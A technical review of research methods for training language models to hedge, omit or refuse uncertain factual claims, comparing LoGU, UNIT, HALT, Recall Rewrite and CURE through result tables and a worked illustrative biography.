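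How much a target omits depends on how bad the original answer was. The formula keeps every refuted claim, as a hedge, only if refuted claims make up no more than a share $\alpha$ of the answer. In the example they make up 40%, so a ratio of 0.4 or higher would hedge all eight. Yang and colleagues used 0.2 for their training data. They drew questions from three sets: Bios, which asks for biographies of 500 people of varying fame; LongFact, with 1,140 questions on 38 topics; and WildHallu, with 7,917 subjects that people had brought up in conversations with chatbots. Applying the formula to the average answer by Mistral-7B, one of the two models they trained, shows how differently it treats the three sets:

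| Question set | Supported claims | Refuted claims | Refuted claims hedged | Refuted claims left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bios | 17.7 | 27.9 | 4.4 | 23.5 |
| LongFact | 28.4 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 0 |
| WildHallu | 20.8 | 8.3 | 5.2 | 3.1 |

The target for an average biography hedges roughly one in six errors and omits the rest without comment, while the target for an average LongFact answer hedges all of them. Because the choice of which errors to hedge is random, a target may include an admission of ignorance about a minor prize but no mention of a missing birth date.

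Human readers found a ratio of 0.2 more helpful than 0.6, though 0.2 did not score best on every measure in automatic tests of several ratios. At 0.6, the formula would hedge almost all of the 28 errors in that average biography.

### The rejected answer and the two training stages

Preference training also needs bad answers, which Yang and colleagues make by swapping the roles of the two groups. They leave refuted claims as assertions and turn some supported claims into hedges, again at random and at the same ratio. In the example, a quarter of the 8 refuted claims is 2, so the bad answer asserts all 8 errors, claims ignorance of 2 true facts and omits the other 10.

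In the first stage, SFT, the model learns to reproduce only the good targets. Since the random choice allows many versions of each target, the researchers keep up to five per answer. This gives about 38,700 examples for Mistral-7B and 37,300 for Llama 3 8B, and roughly three quarters of them come from LongFact. The training adjusts only small add-on matrices in the attention layers. Earlier research suggests that models store facts mainly in other layers, so Yang and colleagues hoped to change how the model expresses its knowledge without changing that knowledge.

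The second stage applies DPO to the fine-tuned model, using about 24,000 pairs. Each question has three answers, ranked from best to worst: the good target, the original answer and the bad answer. These form three pairs, and the higher-ranked answer is preferred in each. Preferring the good target to the original rewards the model for hedging or dropping errors. Preferring the original to the bad answer penalizes it for hedging true facts, and preferring the good target to the bad answer does both.

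But the pairs also differ in the share of flat assertions that are true. In the example, that share is 100% in the good target, 60% in the original and zero in the bad answer. A model could satisfy many of these preferences by making fewer false assertions, without learning where to hedge.

Yang and colleagues report that a model trained with DPO but without the SFT stage doesn't express uncertainty effectively and performs much worse. Their figures are more mixed. On Bios, DPO alone gave a larger share of correct assertions than the full method, 68.7% against 65.4% for Mistral and 74.8% against 71.4% for Llama, and on the other two datasets its share was within about 2.5 points of the full method's. DPO alone placed hedges less accurately in all six comparisons. This may be because the untrained models hardly ever write "I am not sure when", so DPO has few hedges to work with, and in one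 of the three preference pairs the preferred answer has no hedges at all. SFT first makes the phrases likely, and DPO can then adjust where they appear.

### The Varnholt biography with verdicts

In the Varnholt biography, the fact-checker would support the nationality, profession and birth year and refute the university and the medal. With three supported claims, the formula allows 0.75 of a hedge, which has to be rounded to one if the target is to have any. One possible target is:

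> Edda Varnholt is an Austrian hydrologist. Her birth year is 1948. I am not sure where she studied.

This answer omits the medal. Another random draw would omit the university and say "I am not sure which awards she has received". The rejected answer states both false claims without hedging and hedges one true claim, perhaps the birth year. The table compares these texts with the summary-distillation target.

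| Claim | Samples that entail it | Agreement-based target | LoGU target | LoGU rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality (true) | 10 of 10 | stated flatly | stated flatly | left out |
| Profession (true) | 9 of 10 | "almost certain" | stated flatly | left out |
| University (false) | 9 of 10 | "almost certain" | "not sure where" | stated flatly |
| Birth year (true) | 4 of 10 | 40%, with 1951 at 30% | stated flatly | "not sure when" |
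| Medal (false) | 2 of 10 | 20% | left out | stated flatly |

LoGU's target corrects the university, but it also states a birth year that the model gets wrong in six out of ten samples. The rejected answer makes this worse by penalizing a hedge on the birth year, the claim the model is least sure of. If the original answer had happened to give 1951, the checker would have refuted it and the target could have read "I am not sure when she was born", even though the model's knowledge would have been the same. The targets for a single answer thus depend on what the model happened to sample. With enough examples, these accidents should partly average out, since a model that gets about 40% of its uncertain birth years right will be trained on more hedges than assertions for them, provided that the ratio allows for the hedges.

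### Support rates and error counts

The main measure is the support rate, which Yang and colleagues call factual accuracy. It is the share of asserted claims that the fact-checker finds supported, and hedged claims don't count either way. They also report the number of incorrect claims per answer. For comparison, they tried four ways of prompting the untrained models: asking for hedges, adding ten examples of hedged answers, adding ten pairs of hedged and unhedged answers, and asking the model to revise its own draft. The table shows the support rate, then the number of incorrect claims. For prompting, it includes only the method with the highest support rate in each case.

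| Model and question set | Untrained | Best prompt | LoGU, SFT only | LoGU, SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, Bios | 38.8% / 27.9 | 43.6% / 22.3 | 54.5% / 11.4 | 65.4% / 6.5 |
| Mistral, LongFact | 86.2% / 4.6 | 88.5% / 1.9 | 88.6% / 3.2 | 91.3% / 2.1 |
| Mistral, WildHallu | 71.5% / 8.3 | 75.4% / 5.2 | 79.2% / 5.7 | 84.4% / 3.5 |
| Llama, Bios | 51.9% / 20.4 | 60.6% / 9.9 | 58.5% / 11.5 | 71.4% / 4.8 |
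| Llama, LongFact | 85.5% / 7.5 | 89.3% / 2.7 | 87.5% / 4.5 | 91.5% / 2.4 |
| Llama, WildHallu | 74.4% / 6.2 | 84.0% / 2.3 | 78.9% / 5.4 | 86.0% / 2.7 |

The full method has the highest support rate among these in every row. Its gains are largest on biographies, where the untrained models made the most errors, and they also appeared on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions not used in training. With Llama, SFT alone did worse than the best prompt on all three question sets, so most of the gain from training that model comes from the preference stage.

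Prompting led to fewer incorrect claims than the full method in two cases, Mistral on LongFact and Llama on WildHallu, but only because the prompted models made fewer claims overall. Based on the support rate and the number of incorrect claims, the prompted Mistral made about 14 correct claims, compared with 22 after training, and the prompted Llama made about 12, compared with 16.

Yang and colleagues also compared LoGU with methods that score each claim after the model has written its answer, then hedge the lowest-scoring 10%. One of these methods uses semantic entropy, a measure of how widely a model's sampled answers vary in meaning. It placed hedges more accurately than LoGU on Bios, but accuracy is easier when hedging only the most doubtful tenth of claims. The fixed share also limits how much these methods can raise the support rate. Mistral's average biography has about 46 claims,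 of which 28 are wrong. Even if the bottom tenth were all errors, 23 wrong claims would remain unhedged, and the support rate would rise only from 39% to 43%. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how these methods would perform with a threshold suited to each set of questions. A clearer disadvantage of post-generation scoring is that it needs more computation per answer.

### What the answers lose

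Yang and colleagues write that the method maintains the comprehensiveness of the answers. Their own counts for Mistral before and after the full training don't fully bear this out:

| Question set | Correct claims | Incorrect claims | Hedged claims after training | Length in word-pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bios | 17.7 → 12.3 | 27.9 → 6.5 | 6.3 | 400.6 → 255.9 |
| LongFact | 28.4 → 21.8 | 4.6 → 2.1 | 5.4 | 282.6 → 277.9 |
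| WildHallu | 20.8 → 18.9 | 8.3 → 3.5 | 4.5 | 211.9 → 266.7 |

They attribute the shorter biographies to the removal of errors, and errors do make up most of the loss. But the biographies also lost 31% of their correct claims. The LongFact answers lost 23% of theirs and the WildHallu answers 9%, although their length stayed about the same or grew. Hedges add words, so length is a poor measure of how much information an answer gives.

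Llama seems to have lost more correct claims. The same calculation from support rates and error counts gives a drop from about 22 to 12 on Bios and from about 44 to 25 on LongFact, over 40% in both cases. On WildHallu the count fell from about 18 to 16. The training targets keep every supported claim, so this loss is unintended. It presumably happens because the model can't predict exactly which of its claims the checker would have supported, and omits some correct ones that are uncertain.

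Most of the reduction in errors in Mistral's biographies comes from omission. After training, the biographies contain 21 fewer errors but only 6 hedges, so even if every hedge replaced an error, at least 15 errors were omitted rather than hedged. This is close to what the ratio formula prescribes for such answers. On LongFact, where the targets would typically omit nothing, there are 5.4 hedges but only 2.5 fewer errors, so many of the hedges probably replaced correct statements.

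For many readers, a biography with 12 correct claims and 6 errors is still much better than one with 18 correct claims and 28 errors. But the three question sets can't show whether it is as comprehensive, because they have no reference answers that list what a complete response should contain.

### The kinds of fact that the models hedge

The researchers used GPT-4o to sort the hedges in the trained models' Bios answers into eight categories, such as dates, places, occupations and awards. Dates accounted for 26% of the hedges for Mistral and 39% for Llama. Hedges about a person's private life or general background were rare. They were more typical of models that had only been asked to hedge, which often wrote sentences like "I have no detailed information about Annabel's early life". Such sentences don't identify a specific doubtful claim, and the model can still invent a birth date in the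 next line.

The training answers encourage the specific kind, since the rewriting patterns turn a wrong date into "I am not sure when". Dates are also easy for a model to get wrong. The figures don't show how far the model has learned to hedge on dates it is likely to get wrong and how far it has learned to include a sentence about an unknown date in biographies. One published answer, about the fictional king Aegon the Conqueror, suggests some of the latter. The fully trained model correctly gives his birth year as 27 BC, but adds in the same sentence that it isn't sure exactly when he was born. After SFT alone, the model had left out the year, although the untrained model could supply it.

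### Questions that fix the facts to cover

If so much of the improvement comes from omitting facts, it should shrink when the model can't choose which facts to include. *UNCLE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by largely the same team, tests this. It asks for a paragraph that covers a given list of facts, such as a film's length, language, producer and awards, and compares each with the answer in Wikidata, a public database. A requested fact that the paragraph never mentions counts as wrong. A fact counts as known if the model gets it right at least once when asked about it directly five times.

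The table compares LoGU-style training with a simple request to express uncertainty.

| Measure | Llama, prompted | Llama, trained | Mistral, prompted | Mistral, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct share of asserted facts | 58.0% | 51.5% | 52.7% | 53.3% |
| Known facts stated correctly | 81.6% | 57.6% | 78.9% | 62.2% |
| Unknown facts hedged | 1.1% | 40.7% | 2.2% | 37.8% |

Training taught the models to admit ignorance, which they almost never did when only prompted. But the share of their assertions that were correct fell for Llama and hardly changed for Mistral, because the models also stopped stating many facts that they knew. This fits the view that much of the gain on open questions comes from being free to leave things out. It isn't a clean test of that view, because the questions also cover unfamiliar kinds of facts, such as the mass and density of astronomical objects, and the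 generous definition of "known" includes answers that a model finds only once in five attempts, which it has good reason to hedge.

### Verdicts as labels for a confidence score

Developers can also use a fact-checker's verdicts to train a model to state how confident it is in each claim. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) describes one such method, CURE, in which the model lists its claims while it reasons and gives each a confidence score between 0 and 1. Training then adjusts these scores to reflect whether the claims are correct according to external sources. The model can leave low-confidence claims out of its answer. LoGU's training data sets the balance between assertion, hedging and omission, so changing that balance requires building new targets and retraining the model. With numerical confidence, a developer can change the threshold after training, for example to require more certainty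 for medical questions than for film trivia.

Both methods assume that outside verdicts make better labels than the model's own judgment. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) gives some reason to doubt this, though it compared ways of choosing text to train for factual accuracy, not hedging. Training on answers that the model wrote and then filtered by its own internal judgments often produced a more factual model than training on model-written answers supported by reference documents, or on reference texts alone. The advantage held in all three subject areas tested. A possible reason is that outside verdicts let through claims the model guessed correctly, such as Edda Varnholt's birth year, while a filter based on the model's own judgment tends to remove them.

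## Training on answers with unknown claims removed

Fine-tuning data usually consists of answers written by people or stronger models, which contain facts that the model being trained has never learned. *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from LIMA, a set of carefully written training answers. One answer cites "(Klämbt, 2009)" for the claim that glial cells in the brain migrate. SFT raises the probability of every token in that citation. A single example is unlikely to teach the model much about the paper, but it does train the model to produce an author and a year at that point in an answer. After thousands of such examples, a model may produce names and dates wherever they usually appear, whether or not it knows them. If hallucinations arise this way, developers could prevent some of them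 by removing unknown facts from the target answers before training.

### Guessing or interference

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) argue instead, in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, that new facts interfere with similar facts the model already holds. In their basic experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 short questions that it could already answer reliably and 8,000 that it never got right. They then tested it on other questions that it could answer before fine-tuning. Accuracy on these peaked at 93% within the first two epochs, while the model was learning the format, then fell by about 15 points as it memorized the unknown facts. When they left out the unknown facts, accuracy ended at about 96%.

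This result fits both explanations and a third, that the model runs out of storage. The three differ on which new facts should cause harm. If the training teaches guessing, any unknown fact should cause harm, since the model gets the same reward for stating any of them. If storage is the limit, harm should grow with the number of new facts, whatever they are about. If new facts interfere with old ones, harm should depend on how much the new subjects resemble familiar ones.

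To distinguish between these predictions, Kaplan and colleagues assigned made-up places to real countries. Some names were assembled from real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others were random codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds perfectly. With a million new facts, its accuracy on facts it had already known fell by 39 points when the places had name-like names, while the codes lowered it by at most 4 points regardless of the number of new facts. Names with one or two pieces replaced by code caused drops between these two. The table shows results for 10,000 facts, with similarity measured inside the model before fine-tuning.

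| Type of made-up place | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random code | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name with two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name with one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like throughout | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

A simple model of memory explains the pattern. Let a vector $k$ represent each subject and a vector $u$ each possible answer. One training step on a new subject $j$ with answer $a$ changes the score of answer $y$ for an old subject $h$ by roughly

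$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\;u_a-\bar u\rangle\,\langle k_j,\;k_h\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar u$ is the average answer vector under the model's current predictions. The last factor is the overlap between the two subjects. Bergadena overlaps strongly with Milan, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes Milan towards Greece. The random code overlaps less, so the same lesson does less damage. These pushes accumulate over many new facts, and an old fact survives if the model held it firmly enough.

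The evidence for interference is good, but it covers only wrong answers to questions the model used to get right. An invented biography of an obscure person is a different kind of error, because the model never knew the facts. Training could encourage such inventions without harming what the model knows about Milan, and these tests would not detect it. Random codes are also an imperfect control, since a model trained on them might learn a habit of guessing that applies only to codes. Interference and a learned habit of guessing may well both be at work.

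They call for different remedies, however. If the problem is interference, the target answers can stay as they are, as long as the training protects stored facts. Kaplan and colleagues did this with self-distillation, which penalizes the model for moving away from the output probabilities of an earlier copy of itself. The drop in accuracy on known facts shrank from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new ones. Training only the attention layers also worked. The model learned 1% of the unknown facts and kept 93% accuracy on the known ones, compared with 78% after standard training. This supports adjusting only those layers, as LoGU does. Both remedies also helped when the training data was 15,000 ordinary instruction examples. Factual accuracy ended 7.4 points below its peak with standard SFT, 1.7 with self-distillation and 0.9 with attention-only training.

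Neither remedy trains a model to hedge or to decline a question about someone who doesn't appear in its training data. Training it to do either requires changing the target answers.

### Deleting errors from the model's own answers

One way to keep facts the model doesn't know out of a target answer is to have the model write the answer itself. *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (2025) describes a method that does this and then removes the errors. The base model sees four example answers and writes its own. Other language models or simple rules split the answer into fragments: claims in a biography, steps in a math solution, sentences in a medical explanation and lines in a program. Llama 3 405B, a much larger model, then compares the fragments with a reference answer or, for biographies, with the person's Wikipedia article.

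HALT then removes errors in a way that depends on the type of answer. Claims in a biography are largely independent, so HALT deletes the wrong ones and keeps the rest. A wrong step in a calculation invalidates the steps after it, so HALT cuts the solution at the first error and writes "Unsure from here". For a question about what fraction of a rectangle a triangle fills, one target answer calculates the triangle's area and then stops. If nothing in an answer is correct, the target is just "Unsure from here".

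Deleting errors still leaves lucky guesses, which are correct claims the model doesn't actually know. HALT partly corrects for this by sampling five answers to each prompt and ranking them by accuracy. A setting called $\alpha$ determines which one becomes the target. A low $\alpha$ selects a less accurate answer with fewer lucky guesses, which makes the trained model more cautious. For the saint Daniel the Stylite, the target at $\alpha = 0.4$ gives only his date of death. At 0.8 it also gives his approximate birth year, his feast day and the fact that he was a Christian saint.

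The experiments covered Llama 3 8B and 70B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. Correctness is the share of fragments in an answer that are right, and completeness is the number of right fragments divided by the number that a full answer needs. A single Llama 3 70B model, trained at the cautious setting on biographies, mathematics, medicine and coding together, reached 87% correctness, compared with 51% after standard fine-tuning. The paper gives three figures for the cautious model's completeness: 53% of the standard level, 51%, and an average of 25%. The first and last agree if the standard model's completeness was about 47%, so the cautious model probably supplies only about a quarter of what a full answer needs.

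The balance is worse for weaker models. The biographies are of people chosen at random from Wikipedia, many of them little known, and only about 6% of Gemma's and Mistral's claims were correct before fine-tuning, so deleting the errors leaves almost nothing to train on. On a combined measure of correctness and completeness (F1, their harmonic mean), HALT raised the 70B model's biographies from 0.26 to 0.33 but lowered Gemma's from 0.15 to 0.09. On medical questions, a crude baseline that trimmed the ends of the training answers by random amounts did about as well as HALT for both Llama models.

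The biography prompts in the published examples also tell the model to list only facts it is certain about and to write "Unsure from here" when it can't continue. The trained model may be less restrained when a user asks for a biography without these instructions.

A variant called Add-On HALT keeps the doubtful fragments and labels them "Uncertain". For the 70B model, the unlabelled fragments were about as accurate as those in ordinary HALT answers, and the full answers were about as complete as those from standard fine-tuning. The researchers tested the variant only on mathematics, medicine and coding. They left out biographies because a model could add any number of "uncertain" statements to a biography.

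### Deleting or flagging unfamiliar claims

UNIT, the method of Wu and colleagues, works on existing answers by human writers and estimates how familiar each claim is to the model. It needs no repeated sampling. For every word-piece in a claim, the researchers look at the alternatives that the model considered likely at that point. An NLI classifier picks out those that keep the meaning and those that contradict it, and ignores the rest. With $P_t^{\text{same}}$ and $P_t^{\text{contra}}$ for the total probabilities of the two groups at position $t$, the uncertainty of claim $c$ is

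$$u(c)=1-\prod_{t\in c}\frac{P_t^{\text{same}}}{P_t^{\text{same}}+P_t^{\text{contra}}}$$

For example, a model might give 1948 a probability of 0.4 as Edda Varnholt's birth year and spread the other 0.6 over different years. If a year is one word-piece, the uncertainty of 1948 is 0.6. This score takes little compute, but it depends on the claim's wording and the text before it. Longer claims also tend to score as more uncertain, because each additional word-piece multiplies the claim's probability by at most 1.

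Wu and colleagues label the most uncertain quarter of all claims in the training set as unfamiliar, even if the model knows nearly all of them. In one version, UNIT-cut, a language model rewrites each answer using only the remaining claims, or apologizes if none remain. The other, UNIT-ref, leaves the answer unchanged and adds a closing "reflection". An answer about Paris might say that it is the capital of France, has the Eiffel Tower and has two million inhabitants. If only the population is labeled unfamiliar, UNIT-cut removes it, while UNIT-ref keeps it and adds a note at the end that the model isn't sure about it.

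The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B on different amounts of LFRQA, a collection of long answers in seven subject areas, with or without LIMA. The table shows the effect of UNIT-cut when the training data included all of LFRQA. GPT-4o judged informativeness by comparing each answer with one from a model trained on LIMA alone, ignoring whether the answers were true. The informativeness score is the share of wins plus half the share of ties.

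| Model and training data | Support rate, Bios | Support rate, WildHallu | Informativeness, Bios | Informativeness, WildHallu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, LFRQA | 50.2 → 70.5 | 73.8 → 88.9 | 15.6 → 10.0 | 18.8 → 10.5 |
| Llama, LFRQA and LIMA | 46.8 → 64.3 | 73.0 → 86.1 | 26.3 → 12.8 | 27.4 → 12.9 |
| Qwen, LFRQA | 49.6 → 54.4 | 80.6 → 83.1 | 47.5 → 39.7 | 39.9 → 45.2 |
| Qwen, LFRQA and LIMA | 44.6 → 49.9 | 79.8 → 83.0 | 36.3 → 44.7 | 44.9 → 39.0 |

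The support rate rose in all 16 combinations of model and training data, on both question sets. Llama's answers always became less informative, but Qwen's became more informative in 11 of 16 comparisons. Wu and colleagues suggest that weaker models benefit more from removing unknown claims because more of the training data is unfamiliar to them.

UNIT-ref is designed to avoid the loss of detail, and the researchers report that it keeps answers informative while signalling uncertainty. However, it still states doubtful claims flatly in the body of the answer, so a reader who stops early or copies one paragraph misses the warning at the end.

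### Evidence Rewrite and Recall Rewrite

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, compare several ways of keeping unknown claims out of the same training data. They use 3,468 opening requests, each with a human-written answer, from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations written by volunteers. One existing method they test is FLAME (Sheng-Chieh Lin and colleagues, 2024). If a request calls for factual knowledge, FLAME replaces the human answer with one that the base model writes when given similar examples. The method is based on the assumption that a model's own answer contains only what the model knows, so any errors in that answer stay in the training data.

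Evidence Rewrite adds a fact-check to FLAME. The base model writes an answer and then, in a "brainstorming" step, a longer, more detailed one. GPT-4o mini checks the longer answer claim by claim against Wikipedia and combines the supported claims into a new answer, or writes a refusal if too little remains. Unlike LoGU, the method never turns an unsupported claim into a hedge.

Recall Rewrite, the researchers' main proposal, goes back to the human answers and questions the base model about them. It uses no reference text. Another model, GPT-5 mini, does everything except answer the questions:

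1. It splits the human answer into claims and sets aside those that require no factual knowledge, such as opinions or conclusions from the user's own message. These always stay.
2. For each remaining claim, it writes five questions that make sense on their own.
3. The base model answers each question twice, which gives ten answers per claim.
4. GPT-5 mini judges whether each answer entails the claim, contradicts it or is unrelated.
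5. It removes the claims that fail the rule below and rewrites the answer, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left.

Let $e_j$ and $d_j$ be the numbers of answers to question $j$ that entail and contradict the claim. The claim counts as known if

$$\#\{j: e_j\ge 1\}\ge 2\quad\text{and}\quad\#\{j: d_j\ge 1\}\le 2$$

At least two of the five questions must get an answer that entails the claim, and no more than two may get one that contradicts it. The rule requires two entailing answers because a single question might give the answer away, and it allows two contradictions because a vague question can have several good answers.

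To see how strict this is, suppose each of the ten answers is right with the same probability, independently of the others, and contradicts the claim when it is wrong. A claim the model gets right 90% of the time then passes about 95% of the time. At 70%, it passes about half the time, and at 40%, the rate for Edda Varnholt's birth year, it passes about 3% of the time.

For Qwen 3 4B, the main model in the study, the rule kept 79% of the claims that required knowledge. The rewriting turned 302 of the 3,467 usable answers into refusals. The whole procedure cost about $44 in fees, but Becker and colleagues consider it too expensive for the much larger training sets in common use.

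Many of the removed claims were true. One human answer says that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. All ten of the model's answers gave 27%, which is its share of all mass and energy, so the rewriting removed the figure and kept the rest. Other claims were removed more because of the questions than because of what the model knew. A claim that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596 failed because three of the ten answers named the wrong city, although nine gave the right year. About a fifth of the removed claims had no contradicting answer. GPT-5 mini also refused unnecessarily in seven cases where every claim had passed, one of them a simple logic puzzle about pizza.

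### Better answers and fewer answers

The table compares versions of Qwen 3 4B fine-tuned on the same requests. Each question set has 500 prompts. The counts of supported claims are totals over all the answers in a set.

| Training answers | Bios: refusals | Bios: supported claims | Bios: support rate | Bios: FActScore | WildHallu: refusals | WildHallu: supported claims | WildHallu: support rate | WildHallu: FActScore |
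|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% | 34.1 | 2 | 8,059 | 76.6% | 74.4 |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% | 33.4 | 6 | 7,882 | 73.0% | 74.4 |
| UNIT-cut | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% | 43.1 | 0 | 8,111 | 81.2% | 79.4 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% | 39.9 | 1 | 7,842 | 80.1% | 78.3 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% | 76.4 | 55 | 6,157 | 84.2% | 84.1 |

FLAME did no better than standard SFT, which suggests that a model's unchecked answers don't reliably reflect its knowledge. UNIT-cut, though simple, raised the support rate on Bios by nine points and lost almost no supported claims.

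Recall Rewrite has by far the highest FActScore on Bios, at 76.4, but its 252 refusals contribute 50.4 of those points. Becker and colleagues count a refusal as a fully supported answer, whereas the original FActScore leaves refusals out. If refusals counted as zero, Recall Rewrite would score about 26 and standard SFT about 33. Becker and colleagues also attribute the higher score to a more conservative policy, not to better answers at equal coverage.

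The support rate excludes refusals, but refusals still raise it because the model no longer answers the hardest prompts. For the 248 people whom both models described, standard SFT averaged 14.7 true and 15.6 false claims per biography, while Recall Rewrite averaged 10.3 true and 8.0 false. The support rate for these people rose from about 49% to 56%. The other 12 or so points of the 20-point gain come from declining to describe everyone else.

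Most of those refusals were sensible. For 224 of the 252 people, fewer than 40% of the standard SFT model's claims were true. It described one of them, the Danish archer Maja Jager, as a Swedish singer who had appeared at Eurovision. It was mostly right about only one of the 252, the Brazilian president Lula. The refusals on WildHallu were less sensible. The standard model was mostly right about eight of the 55 refused subjects, including Lovenox, a blood thinner, for which all 21 of its claims were true.

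The number of refusals in the training data has a large effect. When Becker and colleagues kept the same rule for claims but included only 100 refusals instead of 302, refusals on Bios fell from 252 to 66, and the support rate fell from 56.2% to 43.9%, slightly below UNIT-cut. Much of Recall Rewrite's advantage on biographies therefore seems to come from examples of refusing, and less from removing single claims. Careful selection of claims still makes some difference, since a stricter rule, which required three questions to draw two entailing answers each, brought the support rate back up to 49.8% with about the same number of refusals. When the researchers varied the share of known claims directly, the support rate was highest when all the claims were known.

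OLMo 3 7B showed the same pattern to a lesser degree. Recall Rewrite raised its support rate on Bios from 37.3% to 47.3% and its refusals from 3 to 120, while supported claims fell from 5,347 to 3,730. Alibaba's own instruction-trained version of Qwen 3 4B was about as cautious as the Recall Rewrite version, refusing 243 of the biographies with a support rate of 60.5%, but it gave 6,100 supported claims, more than twice as many. Alibaba's model went through far more training, so the comparison is weak evidence about the value of removing unknown claims. It does show that a model of this size can refuse half the biographies and still write detailed answers to the rest.

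#### Refusing the right questions

If training on unknown facts teaches guessing, removing them should help a model decline questions that have no answer. UnknownBench tests this with three sets of questions, each half answerable and half unanswerable. The unanswerable questions contain a false premise (FalseQA), ask about an invented concept (NEC), or are ordinary questions with nouns replaced by things that don't exist (RefuNQ). The table shows the change from standard SFT to Recall Rewrite. The last column is calculated from the published precision and recall.

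| Question set | Unanswerable questions refused | Answerable questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | 57% → 64% | 12% → 23% |
| NEC | 44% → 66% | 12% → 27% |
| RefuNQ | 51% → 79% | 24% → 47% |

Recall Rewrite refused more of the unanswerable questions in every set, but it also refused about twice as many of the answerable ones. On RefuNQ it refused nearly half of the answerable questions. Across both kinds of question, the share of correct decisions rose by about 4 points on NEC and 3 on RefuNQ and fell by 2 on FalseQA. The model became somewhat better at telling the two kinds apart and much more likely to refuse either kind.

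The extra refusals extend to requests that need no facts. Recall Rewrite only slightly lowered the average score on four tests of general ability, from 69.8 to 68.9. The tests cover coding, mathematics, following instructions and common misconceptions. But in the instruction test, the trained model refused 30 of 541 requests, mostly for jokes, poems and opinions. The training data contained refusals of this kind, including one in reply to "Tell me a funny joke!" The model followed instructions as well as before on the requests it didn't refuse.

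### Omitting a claim or hedging it

CURE gives each claim a confidence score and leaves the decision about what to omit until the model answers. A further prompt turns the claims above the developer's threshold into an answer, with the confidence printed beside each. To train the confidences, *Think Through Uncertainty* uses DPO pairs with the same claims but different confidence statements, so that the model can't satisfy the preference by changing its facts. A later stage rewards correct claims and leaves the confidence statements alone. When the researchers rewarded both at once, about 95% of the stated confidences rose above 0.9. The full method raised the share of correct claims in biographies by Llama 3.1 8B from 45.7% to 65.9%. Its confidences separated true from false claims with an AUROC of 0.67 on FactBench, a set of real user requests, and 0.68 on biographies, where the untrained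 model's token probabilities did slightly better at 0.69. A threshold on such scores will discard many true claims, but these are still in the model's initial output, whereas the rewriting methods train the model not to write them.

The Varnholt biography shows what this means for a reader. HALT and Evidence Rewrite begin with the model's own answer and delete the false university and the invented medal:

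> Edda Varnholt is an Austrian hydrologist. Her birth year is 1948.

Recall Rewrite begins with a human-written biography, which would give her real university, say Innsbruck, and no Linden Medal. Asked where she studied, the model nearly always answers Graz, which contradicts the biography, so Innsbruck goes. The birth year almost certainly goes too:

> Edda Varnholt is an Austrian hydrologist.

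Everything in this sentence is true, but it leaves out the model's partial information about her birth year. The samples gave 1948 four times out of ten and 1951 three times. If they are well calibrated, someone searching a register of births for those two years would have about a 70% chance of finding her. A hedged answer can include both years and how likely each is. The short answer also gives no sign that anything is missing, so the reader can't tell whether the model left out her birth year because it was uncertain or because the year seemed unimportant. With even "I am not sure when she was born", the reader would know to look elsewhere.

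Omitting the medal is better than hedging it. Even with a 20% hedge, the biography would mention a prize she never received, and a biography with dozens of such hedges would be tedious and mostly false. The results on Bios suggest that both situations are common. For the people whom Recall Rewrite refused to describe, only about 22% of the claims after standard SFT were true, and some of those were generic statements that would fit almost anyone. Hedging all of them would have preserved little useful information. For the people it did describe, the average answer lost 4.4 true claims along with 7.6 false ones. Hedging could have kept those true claims, but it would also have kept many of the false ones.

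## What such training can teach in principle

A model trained either to hedge weak claims or to omit them must do so using only the prompt and its own text so far, without the samples or verdicts behind its training targets. Some limits on what it can learn this way follow from elementary probability and a few published arguments.

### Fitting the pool of hedged answers

With unlimited data, the average SFT loss splits into two parts. If $p^*$ is the distribution of target answers to a prompt and $q$ is the model's, the standard identity is

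$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p^*}[-\log q(y\mid x)]=H(p^*)+\text{KL}(p^*\,\|\,q)$$

The entropy $H(p^*)$ doesn't depend on the model, and the KL divergence is zero only when $q$ equals $p^*$. A perfectly trained model therefore produces hedged answers in the same proportions as the training pool.

Eikema and colleagues use this to argue that FUT leaves a model's beliefs unchanged. Let $f$ be the procedure that adds hedges to a sampled answer $y$, and let $n$ reduce an answer to its content, ignoring hedges. If hedging never alters the content, then $n(f(y))=n(y)$ for every sample, so the hedged answers have the same distribution of contents as the original samples. The model would still give 1948 as Edda Varnholt's birth year 40% of the time and 1951 30% of the time. The proof doesn't depend on the hedges being right, so attaching "certain" to every sample would also preserve the beliefs.

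The proof assumes that samples are drawn directly from the model's probabilities and that nobody selects among them afterwards. Summary distillation samples at a temperature of 0.7, which would turn shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% for the four birth years into about 46%, 31%, 17% and 6%, if each year is one word-piece. FUT balances its training set across confidence bands, which the proof doesn't cover. If the balancing kept every answer of 1948 but only half of the others, the share for 1948 would rise from 40% to 57%.

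The argument no longer holds if the training targets drop claims. Two of the ten Varnholt samples mention the Linden Medal, and deleting it from both lowers its probability in the targets from 20% to zero. A developer may want this, but it changes what the model asserts as well as how it hedges.

A summary changes the distribution in another way, because it merges several samples into one text. If every target gives 1948 a 40% chance and 1951 a 30% chance, nearly every answer from the trained model will mention both years in much the same hedged sentence, so sampling it again no longer reveals the original uncertainty. To check whether the 40% is faithful, one has to compare it with samples from the model before training.

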